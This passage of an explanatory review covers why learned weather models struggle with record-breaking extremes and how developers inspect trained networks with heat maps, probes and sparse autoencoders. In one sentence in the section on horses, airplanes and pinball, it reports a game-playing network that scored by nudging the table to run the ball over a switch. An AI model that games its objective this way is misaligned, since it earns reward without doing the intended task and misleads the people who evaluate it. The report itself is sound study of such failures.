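They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

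Hurricane Lee in 2023 was one of the 20. Its winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. The researchers ran 255 forecasts of it with each version, from 51 starting states and five networks. In the versions trained on all the data or with a random quarter removed, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost every forecast, though about a day late. In the version trained without strong cyclones, every forecast had the storm weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

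The results were the same for the other 19 storms. When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below the 988 hPa threshold, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken towards pressures found in their training data.

The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the weakness. The usual scores would not have revealed it, since the three versions were similarly accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. The networks trained with strong cyclones could forecast them with no noticeable loss of global accuracy, so the brittleness of the others came from a gap in their data rather than from a trade-off with accuracy on ordinary weather.

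The reduced data still included very low pressures, because the researchers had left in storms outside the tropics, which reach the same pressures. Those storms did not help, probably because their winds relate to pressure differently. In the tropics, winds strengthen markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, while in the middle latitudes low pressure often comes with light winds.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean helped networks forecast them in another. Networks trained without one basin's strong cyclones still forecast that every tested storm there would intensify, and many of the pressures they forecast were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset, but they did somewhat worse overall, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

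Had the successful networks learned the physics of a cyclone? Sun and colleagues checked one law. Away from the surface, the pull towards the low-pressure centre roughly balances the forces that come from the wind's rotation:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this law, but the forecast storms did not within about 200 km of the centre. Networks trained on all the data did no better than networks trained without strong cyclones. A network can evidently forecast that a storm will become very strong without getting this balance right.

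The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. The researchers conjecture that other learned models would behave similarly because they learn in much the same way. The test was also severe, since the model had to forecast Category 5 storms after training on none stronger than Category 2, while real records can be broken by much smaller margins.

### Dubai's rain in April 2024

During the Dubai storm of April 2024, rainfall in ERA5, averaged over a square 100 km across, peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for the area in the learned models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two learned models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, still predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted a peak below 33 mm.

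GraphCast and AIFS evidently did not use location as a shortcut, although they could have, since Dubai is nearly always dry. The paper considers two explanations. In extrapolation, a network learns from weaker storms near Dubai and extends the pattern to stronger ones. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere. The training data included many such storms between 20° and 50° north, some with more rain than Dubai had. The paper reports no evidence of extrapolation and favours translocation, based on further training on altered data and an analysis of which parts of the input affect the rainfall forecast.

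That fits the results for single ocean basins, but it is weaker evidence because it concerns mainly one storm, and retraining GraphCast or AIFS from random weights without the similar storms would have taken too much computing power. The storm also doesn't show that learned models are better than physics-based ones, because ECMWF's physics-based model forecast it well too.

### Records in heat, cold and wind

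*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every record broken on land outside Antarctica in 2020, rather than single events. Each grid point has a separate record for each calendar month. Its August heat record, for example, is the highest August temperature there in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points.

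The learned models mostly beat HRES across all the weather of 2020. GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors at most lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it is for), though Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, did not. All three had smaller errors for wind. But on record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts. The same happened in 2018.

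The learned models also forecast fewer records than occurred and underestimated how extreme the events were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less or not at all. Zhang and colleagues inferred that learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

### Even a perfect average is too low on record days

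Inferring a cap is statistically problematic. Developers mostly train these learned models to minimise squared error or something close to it, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If the afternoon has equal chances of reaching 35 °C or 43 °C, depending on whether a front arrives in time, the best forecast by this measure is 39 °C, even though that temperature will not occur.

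Suppose a forecaster knows all there is to know three days ahead. Tomorrow week's details don't matter; what can happen follows a normal distribution with mean 39 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The record is one standard deviation above the mean, so it has a 16% chance of falling. The forecaster issues the mean, 39 °C, which over all such days is neither too high nor too low. Now keep only the days on which the temperature passed some cutoff:

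| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature on them | Shortfall of the 39 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 41 °C (any record) | 16% | 42.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 43 °C (record broken by over 2 °C) | 2.3% | 43.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 45 °C (record broken by over 4 °C) | 0.1% | 45.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows nearly in a straight line, even though the example has no cap, because the sample no longer includes the days when the same forecast was too high. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove more generally that for any fixed state of knowledge, an ideal average forecast is too low on the days kept, and raising the cutoff never shrinks the shortfall. They add that real curves mix many places and situations, so the proof does not settle their exact shape.

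This selection effect explains why a learned model's error would grow with the margin, but it does not by itself explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same normal distribution, its forecasts would also average 39 °C and fall short by an average of 3.1 °C on record days. Its scatter would add to the error, giving a root mean square error of about 3.8 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the average forecast. HRES could do better only if it forecast higher temperatures, contained more information about the particular day, was compared with an average forecast that was not ideal, or benefited from the data used to score it.

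Zhang and colleagues checked for this selection effect by choosing cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, though on a much smaller set of cases. If anything, this check should favour an ideal average forecast over a single run, because it includes the single run only when that run is extreme. Selection alone therefore cannot explain their result.

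### Misses and false alarms

Zhang, the lead author, is also a co-author of *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares HRES with operational versions of three learned models on the records of 2022. All four models face the same reference data. When the researchers scored only the days on which a record fell, HRES again generally won. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, the learned models generally won at longer lead times. The counts, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, show why:

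| Record | Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 37% |
| | Aurora | 65% | 22% |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% |

Aurora is a learned model from Microsoft. HRES predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. A score based only on record days favours this overprediction because it leaves out the days when HRES predicted a record that didn't occur. The other score favours underprediction because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Neither score suits everyone; a city that can open cooling centres cheaply, for example, should give more weight to misses.

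For heat and cold, the learned models mostly raise fewer false alarms but miss more records. GraphCast does the same for wind, but the trade-off is worse. For every 100 wind records that occurred, it raised about 19 false alarms, compared with 62 for HRES, but it caught only 9 of the records, compared with 38. A user for whom false alarms are very harmful might still prefer GraphCast, although each of its warnings was slightly less likely to be right.

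A user can correct part of this. In the example above, someone who knows the usual spread of 2 °C can read a forecast of 39 °C as a 16% chance of a record, rather than as a prediction that the record will stand. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather contained somewhat less, and that the differences in score came mostly from poor calibration. However, they fitted their corrections to the same data they used to score the models, so a real user could expect to gain less.

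### Which data count as the truth

Thermometers don't cover every grid point, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. Two options are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, which is the estimate HRES starts each forecast from. Both rely on versions of ECMWF's physics-based model, but they often disagree. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

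Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the single-value forecasts for 2020 against both. They kept the forecasts and the list of records from ERA5 fixed and changed only the data used to measure the error. Two days ahead, the root mean square errors were:

| Cases | Scored against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | ERA5 | 1.60 °C | 0.98 °C |
| All temperatures | Operational analysis | 0.96 °C | 1.36 °C |
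| Heat records | ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Heat records | Operational analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Wind records | ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Wind records | Operational analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For temperature, each model does better on the data it is closer to. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, and HRES starts from the operational analysis. The heat ranking also reversed among cases where both models predicted a record, so Zhang's check against selection does not stop that ranking from depending on the choice of data. For records that occurred, the wind ranking never changed.

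In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, a common practice meant to be fair to both. The two models' errors were almost equal across all temperatures (0.96 and 0.98 °C), but HRES was well ahead on heat records (0.87 °C, against 1.42 °C for GraphCast). Part of that lead is an artefact, because the records were selected using ERA5 and the selection effect therefore falls fully on GraphCast, which is also scored against ERA5. If the records for HRES are selected using the operational analysis, its error rises to 1.16 °C, which is still lower than GraphCast's. HRES also won when Zhang and colleagues used the operational analysis both to select the records and to score all the models, including a GraphCast fine-tuned on it. The choice of data can reverse a ranking, but it does not explain all their results.

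### Learned ensembles

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of forecast from both types of model. Newer learned models produce ensembles, which are sets of possible outcomes, and developers train the spread of those outcomes as well as their average. If 8 of an ensemble's 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 16%.

The Brier score for such a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. When the true chance is 16%, a forecaster who says 16% scores 0.13 on average, one who always says 0% scores 0.16, and one who says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggeration doesn't pay, because every day counts. A related score also takes account of how far past the record the temperature goes. For a forecast that gives probability F(z) to temperatures up to z, it is the integral of

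(F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})²

over all z above the record, where x is the actual temperature and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used both scores to compare four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Measured against ERA5, all four did better on heat and cold records at every lead time tested. Two days ahead, they improved the second score by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were smaller, at 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles improved the second score by 16% to 19%, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

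The researchers then moved the threshold further past the old record, in units of how much the month's extreme normally varies from year to year. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage grew to between 55% and 62% at two units. This is weak evidence against a cap, because it rests on only 28 pairs of place and time, some of them probably from the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days without such a record, when the physics-based ensemble gave these extreme temperatures about eight times as much probability as their frequency justified, which worsened its score. On the 28 cases, three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physics-based one. The results for cold are more reliable because there were 203 cases at the same distance past the record. All four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based one on those cases, and Google's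 WeatherNext 2 had about half its error.

For wind, the AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble tended to shrink as the margin above the record grew and as lead time increased. At two units above the record and a lead time of ten days, WeatherNext 2 and another of the four models were about 5% worse than the ensemble, though ArchesWeatherGen remained better than the ensemble throughout.

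The results also depended on the reference data. When scored against the operational analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their lead at the edge of the heat record, though most regained it at more extreme temperatures. Wessel and colleagues found the reverse for WeatherNext 2 and an operational GenCast, which were fine-tuned on the operational analysis. Both clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on that analysis but not consistently on ERA5.

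The researchers used readings from 5,778 weather stations to break the tie. Neither WeatherNext 2 nor GenCast had trained directly on these readings, although both reconstructions use them. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. Still, 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

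Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, as weather services do before publishing a forecast. When scored against the operational analysis, the corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ensembles, but its Brier score was still worse. Their study covers one variable in one year, and they say it does not rule out that learned models have trouble extrapolating.

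### Cyclones again

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than heat, because a forecast has to get both the path and the strength right. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compares learned ensembles with ECMWF's on 178 cyclones. In 2025, the network behind WeatherNext 2 forecast a storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. An operational GenCast did so for 78%. Both were also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm.

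They were not as good at predicting how strong those winds would be. Both tended to underestimate peak winds for roughly the first half of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Some of this weakness may come from the training data, because ERA5 also underestimates peak winds. Fine-tuning on the operational analysis did not remove the bias.

Accurate forecasts of a cyclone's path are not evidence that a model can extrapolate, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not unusual. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones also predicted paths well, but their predictions of strength were badly wrong. Most of the 178 storms were not record-breaking either, since the study's threshold was winds of at least 64 knots.

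### How much of the brittleness is left

Errors grow steadily with the margin by which a record is broken, but this is weak evidence that learned models have a cap on the values they can predict. Even a perfect forecaster trained to predict the average would show the same pattern if it were scored only on record days. Learned ensembles now do as well as or better than physics-based models in most comparisons on local heat and cold records, so the claim that learned models as a class do worse on these records no longer holds. The exceptions depend largely on the reference data.

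More of the original finding holds for wind. HRES had smaller errors than the learned single-value models on observed wind records, regardless of which data were used to select the records or measure the error, and the learned ensembles are least reliable for wind far beyond the record. But the evidence is mixed, because the learned models were more accurate against ERA5 when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only cases in which both HRES and a learned model predicted a wind record.

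The objections barely weaken the FourCastNet experiment. Its networks differed only in their training data. They shared the same training objective, test storms and reference, so averaging and selection would have affected them all alike. The good results on local heat records do not contradict the experiment either, because a record for London or Dubai can resemble an event from another part of the world. The networks that failed had no comparable tropical cyclone from any region in their training data.

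An ensemble trained without strong cyclones might do better, since it could give some probability to a storm stronger than any in its data even if its average forecast stayed too weak. Testing this would require training such an ensemble, an experiment of the kind that Wessel and colleagues recommend. Giving rare storms more weight in training cannot help with storms that are absent from the data. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to use physics-based models to generate storms stronger than any on record and add them to the training data, though researchers would first have to work out how to fit these storms into realistic global weather.

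## What developers can find out by inspecting a trained system

The FourCastNet networks that could not forecast strong cyclones had a gap in their training data that the researchers had created themselves. But networks trained on identical data can also behave differently on unfamiliar cases, and developers then have to look inside the trained networks to explain the difference. Such inspection has exposed several shortcuts that accuracy tests had missed, though current methods can't establish that a network has no shortcuts.

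### The same test score from different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, name underspecification, where models with the same test score behave differently elsewhere, as a key reason why trained systems fail in use. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

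β − 1/D.

Data from early in an epidemic determine the growth rate, β − 1/D, but not the transmission rate β or the average infectious period D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 and D 10 days, or β could be 0.7 and D 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D.

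An epidemiologist can catch the error by looking at D, because doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious. Nobody can check a neural network's weights this way, and this opacity makes brittleness harder to deal with. Training settles on one of many possible solutions, and developers can't tell them apart with the held-out test or by reading the weights.

To see how much the solutions differ in practice, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network from Google's Big Transfer (BiT) family, all from the same pretrained weights, and varied only the random elements of the fine-tuning. The average accuracies, with standard deviations between copies in percentage points, were:

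| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test, and a copy's ordinary score did little to predict its score on the distorted images. Still, the choice of seed accounts for only a small part of the brittleness, because the average copy lost 56 points on pixelated images and even the best seed would have reduced that loss by only a few points.

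Models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on ObjectNet, yet pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 51% of its images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same categories. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because three-quarters of the answers on ObjectNet are wrong, and an image can be mislabeled in many ways.

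The researchers also trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, the disease the system in the Thai clinics was meant to find. The copies differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning. Their ability to separate diseased eyes from healthy ones varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Some extra variation was likely because there were only 287 photographs from the new camera, but a statistical test gave a 0.7% probability that sample size alone would produce so large a difference. Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one.

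The random seed can affect how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model, using different seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed about equally well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but they differed in how closely their associations between gender and occupation matched the share of women in each job (correlations of 0.3 to 0.7).

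These results are fairly encouraging about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If a procedure can produce many equally accurate models and some are more robust, a developer can choose one of those without losing accuracy on the familiar test. D'Amour and colleagues draw the same conclusion. But the developer needs a test for the relevant change, and can't run one if the change is, for example, a camera that doesn't exist yet.

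### Why the weights are hard to read

A layer of a network consists of units that each compute one number. A network would be much easier to interpret if each unit stood for one recognisable feature of the input.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features. Grass in the image adds 1 to unit A, snow adds 1 to unit B, and printed text adds 1 to both. Unit A responds to grass and to text, so a developer who knows only that it is active can't tell which is present. No unit is specific to text, which is spread over both. If both units are at 1, the image may contain text, or it may contain grass and snow. This encoding works well enough if grass and snow rarely appear together.

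The weights are also ambiguous. If unit A responds to both grass and text, a large weight from it to the answer "cow" could mean that the network uses grass to recognise cows, or text, or both. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), a review, calls units that respond to several features polysemantic. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and developers don't start with a list of the features.

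### How a heat map is computed

A heat map lets developers inspect a system without having to interpret its weights. It gives each pixel in an image a number for its importance to one possible answer and shows that number as a colour.

The simplest version uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "horse" on image x, the importance of pixel i is

∂S/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes it, as in training, but carries the calculation through to the pixels.

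Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which can change which pixels look most important. For example, suppose the score is 2x₁ + x₂, where the first pixel is nearly black (0.1) and the second nearly white (0.9). The gradients are 2 and 1, so the first pixel looks more important, but the products are 0.2 and 0.9, which rank the second higher. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, while the product measures how much the pixel adds to the score. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies.

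Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output score and passes it back through the layers. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's share is 4 and it received 6 from one unit and 2 from another, it passes back 3 and 1. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Developers could use such a map to explain a known failure, find an unknown one, or show that a system has none. Each use needs stronger evidence than the one before.

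### Horses, airplanes and pinball

A heat map exposed a previously unknown failure in an image classifier that had passed its accuracy tests. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image. Both were very accurate at recognising horses in a collection of 9,963 photographs. Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

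The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier's "horse" answers much weaker but made almost no difference to the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heat map, which only identified the tag as a possible cause.

The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to the facial expressions of the people questioning him.

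Looking at heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar maps. It showed that the older classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright photographs, and by the tag in wide ones. It also showed that the deep network had learned to use plain blue borders as a sign of an airplane. The network accepts only square images, so other images have their borders filled in, and for airplanes the filling is mostly plain blue. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 categories by eye.

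One network played a pinball video game better than people. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced its moves did not highlight the flippers. The network scored by nudging the table so that the ball ran back and forth over a switch. A real pinball machine would soon penalise this nudging.

### Faults in models trained without labels

Developers often build special-purpose systems on top of a model trained without labels, so a fault in that model can spread to every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to look for such faults. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

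A COVID-19 classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients from one of its two data sources. This failure was already visible in the results, and the maps explained it by highlighting text on the X-rays.

Explanation maps for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, showed that its similarity score for two images of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the corner. When researchers added a logo to every image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, which made the classifier more robust without lowering its accuracy on the original images. Its accuracy was then 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% on the images with logos.

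Another experiment involved a factory inspection program that scores products by how much their photographs differ from those of flawless ones and flags any product whose score is too high. LRP maps, which this time also separated coarse patterns from fine ones, showed that part of the score came from fine-grained noise in the background. As a result, the program can miss defects when the noise decreases. For example, if noise contributes 100 to every product's score and a defect adds 30, a threshold of 115 separates good products from bad. If smoother images cut the noise to 50, the defective product scores 80 and passes inspection.

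The researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, one that smooths out fine detail. The share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which counts both missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all the images beforehand raised the score to 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one, so robustness again improved without a loss in familiar conditions.

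In both experiments, Kauffmann and colleagues used the maps to find a weakness and chose a change that would exploit it. Performance dropped as expected, but because the changes were targeted, the size of the drops doesn't show how much harm these faults do in ordinary use. The faults are probably common, since *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found faulty reasoning of this kind in every detector it examined, at least in some cases.

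### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative importance broke down almost at once, but people could still make out a bird in the map after several layers had been randomised.

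A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images and did no better than chance on new ones, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. The maps from the methods that failed look plausible to people because they outline the object, much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that needs no training.

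Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a map of pure noise would pass the randomisation test, since two samples of noise are never alike. Five of the six authors had worked on the horse study, which used LRP, a method that does badly on the test. They also argue that some similarity between maps made before and after randomisation is to be expected. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of upper layers can make the lake affect the output. This is a fair point about randomising only the upper layers, but it does not explain why guided backpropagation gave the same maps after every layer had been randomised.

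Binder and colleagues prefer to test a map by covering parts of the image and checking whether the score falls most where the map shows high importance. On that test, guided backpropagation and LRP did better than gradient maps. The two results may be compatible. In most photographs the network relies on the object, so a map that only outlines the object will often mark the right pixels. Such a map would be misleading only when the network uses something else.

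The choice of task also affects whether a saliency method passes a sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Researchers still run the original check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it is weak evidence that a saliency map is right.

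### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

To measure how well inspection finds unknown faults, researchers need networks whose faults they know but the inspectors don't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained such networks by planting shortcuts in three sets of images: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some networks, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. For others, they used images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

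They scored the similarity of two heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A developer who suspects that a network relies on the tag can therefore confirm it. But maps of normal networks, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so heat maps can raise false alarms about any conspicuous object. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

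On X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods gave clearly different maps for the faulty and normal networks (similarities of 0.35 to 0.39). This difference is of little practical use, because a developer has no normal copy of the network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that is absent from the X-ray.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Heat maps and two other kinds of explanation each lowered the median to 3, so people became less confident in the classifier but did not reject it. Telling people about possible shortcuts helped with only one of the methods, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies,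 and the median there fell to 2.

In the horse study, by contrast, inspection did find an unsuspected shortcut. The tag there was visible and appeared in many of the images examined, and the researchers were experts who could edit the photographs to check. A developer with access to the training data can often arrange the same conditions, so the results on images without the tag probably understate what such a developer can find. Those results are more relevant to a hospital that buys a finished system and has only its own X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare them.

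### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A heat map shows which parts of an input a network relies on, but not how it uses them. To find out more, researchers have looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes. They recorded the values of a layer's units for many chess positions, then fitted a linear formula to predict a concept, such as king safety, from those values. If this formula predicts the concept better than one fitted to the board itself, the network has computed something related to that concept.

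Many concepts passed this test, although the probes did not capture them completely. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position mostly followed the value of the pieces on the board, while king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run developed in nearly the same way, so this pattern was not entirely due to chance. But McGrath and colleagues warn that probes measure only correlation. A network can contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move.

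Probes also find only the concepts that people think to test for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for patterns that were missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They turned these into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen so that it can regroup on the other side. After studying such examples, all four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often.

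This is good evidence that people can learn some of what an opaque system has learned, although the sample of four players is small. We can't infer much about brittleness from it, because the study measured agreement with AlphaZero, and a player who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would also have scored better.

### Splitting protein models into features

Newer work tries to recover a network's features without choosing the concepts in advance. Much of it concerns protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden amino acids in the sequences that make up proteins. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the units of the first as a longer list of features, most of them zero. *PairSAE* (2026) gives a common form:

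h = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dh + c.

Here x lists the values of the units, h lists the features, and x̂ is an approximate reconstruction of x from h. The function σ keeps h from going negative. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. In the example with grass, snow and text, two units at 1 could mean either text alone or grass and snow together. A sparse autoencoder would favour text because it takes one active feature instead of two.

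*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) expands the 320 units in each layer of a small model into 10,240 features and examines whether some match the local shape of the protein. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 features from a much larger model, exactly 64 of which are active for each amino acid. GPT-5 wrote a description of each feature and assigned 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalysis.

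A language model's description of a feature needs checking, because the feature may also respond to things the description leaves out. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses known biological annotations while training the autoencoder, so that features correspond to established concepts. This makes the features easier to name, but it may make the method less likely to find something biologists haven't thought of.

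A list of named features does not explain a failure either. To explain one, researchers would have to find a wrong answer, switch off the feature they suspect, and see whether the answer improves, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the text features in CLIP. Related work mentioned in the ESMC study suggests this might work for proteins, since adjusting a model's features steered the sequences it generated.

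### Can inspection rule out failures?

To show that a system has no serious shortcut, developers would have to rule one out for every input it might receive. Heat maps cover only the images someone examines, and probes only the concepts someone tests. A sparse autoencoder covers more, but it reconstructs the units' activations only approximately, so a shortcut could be in the part it leaves out.

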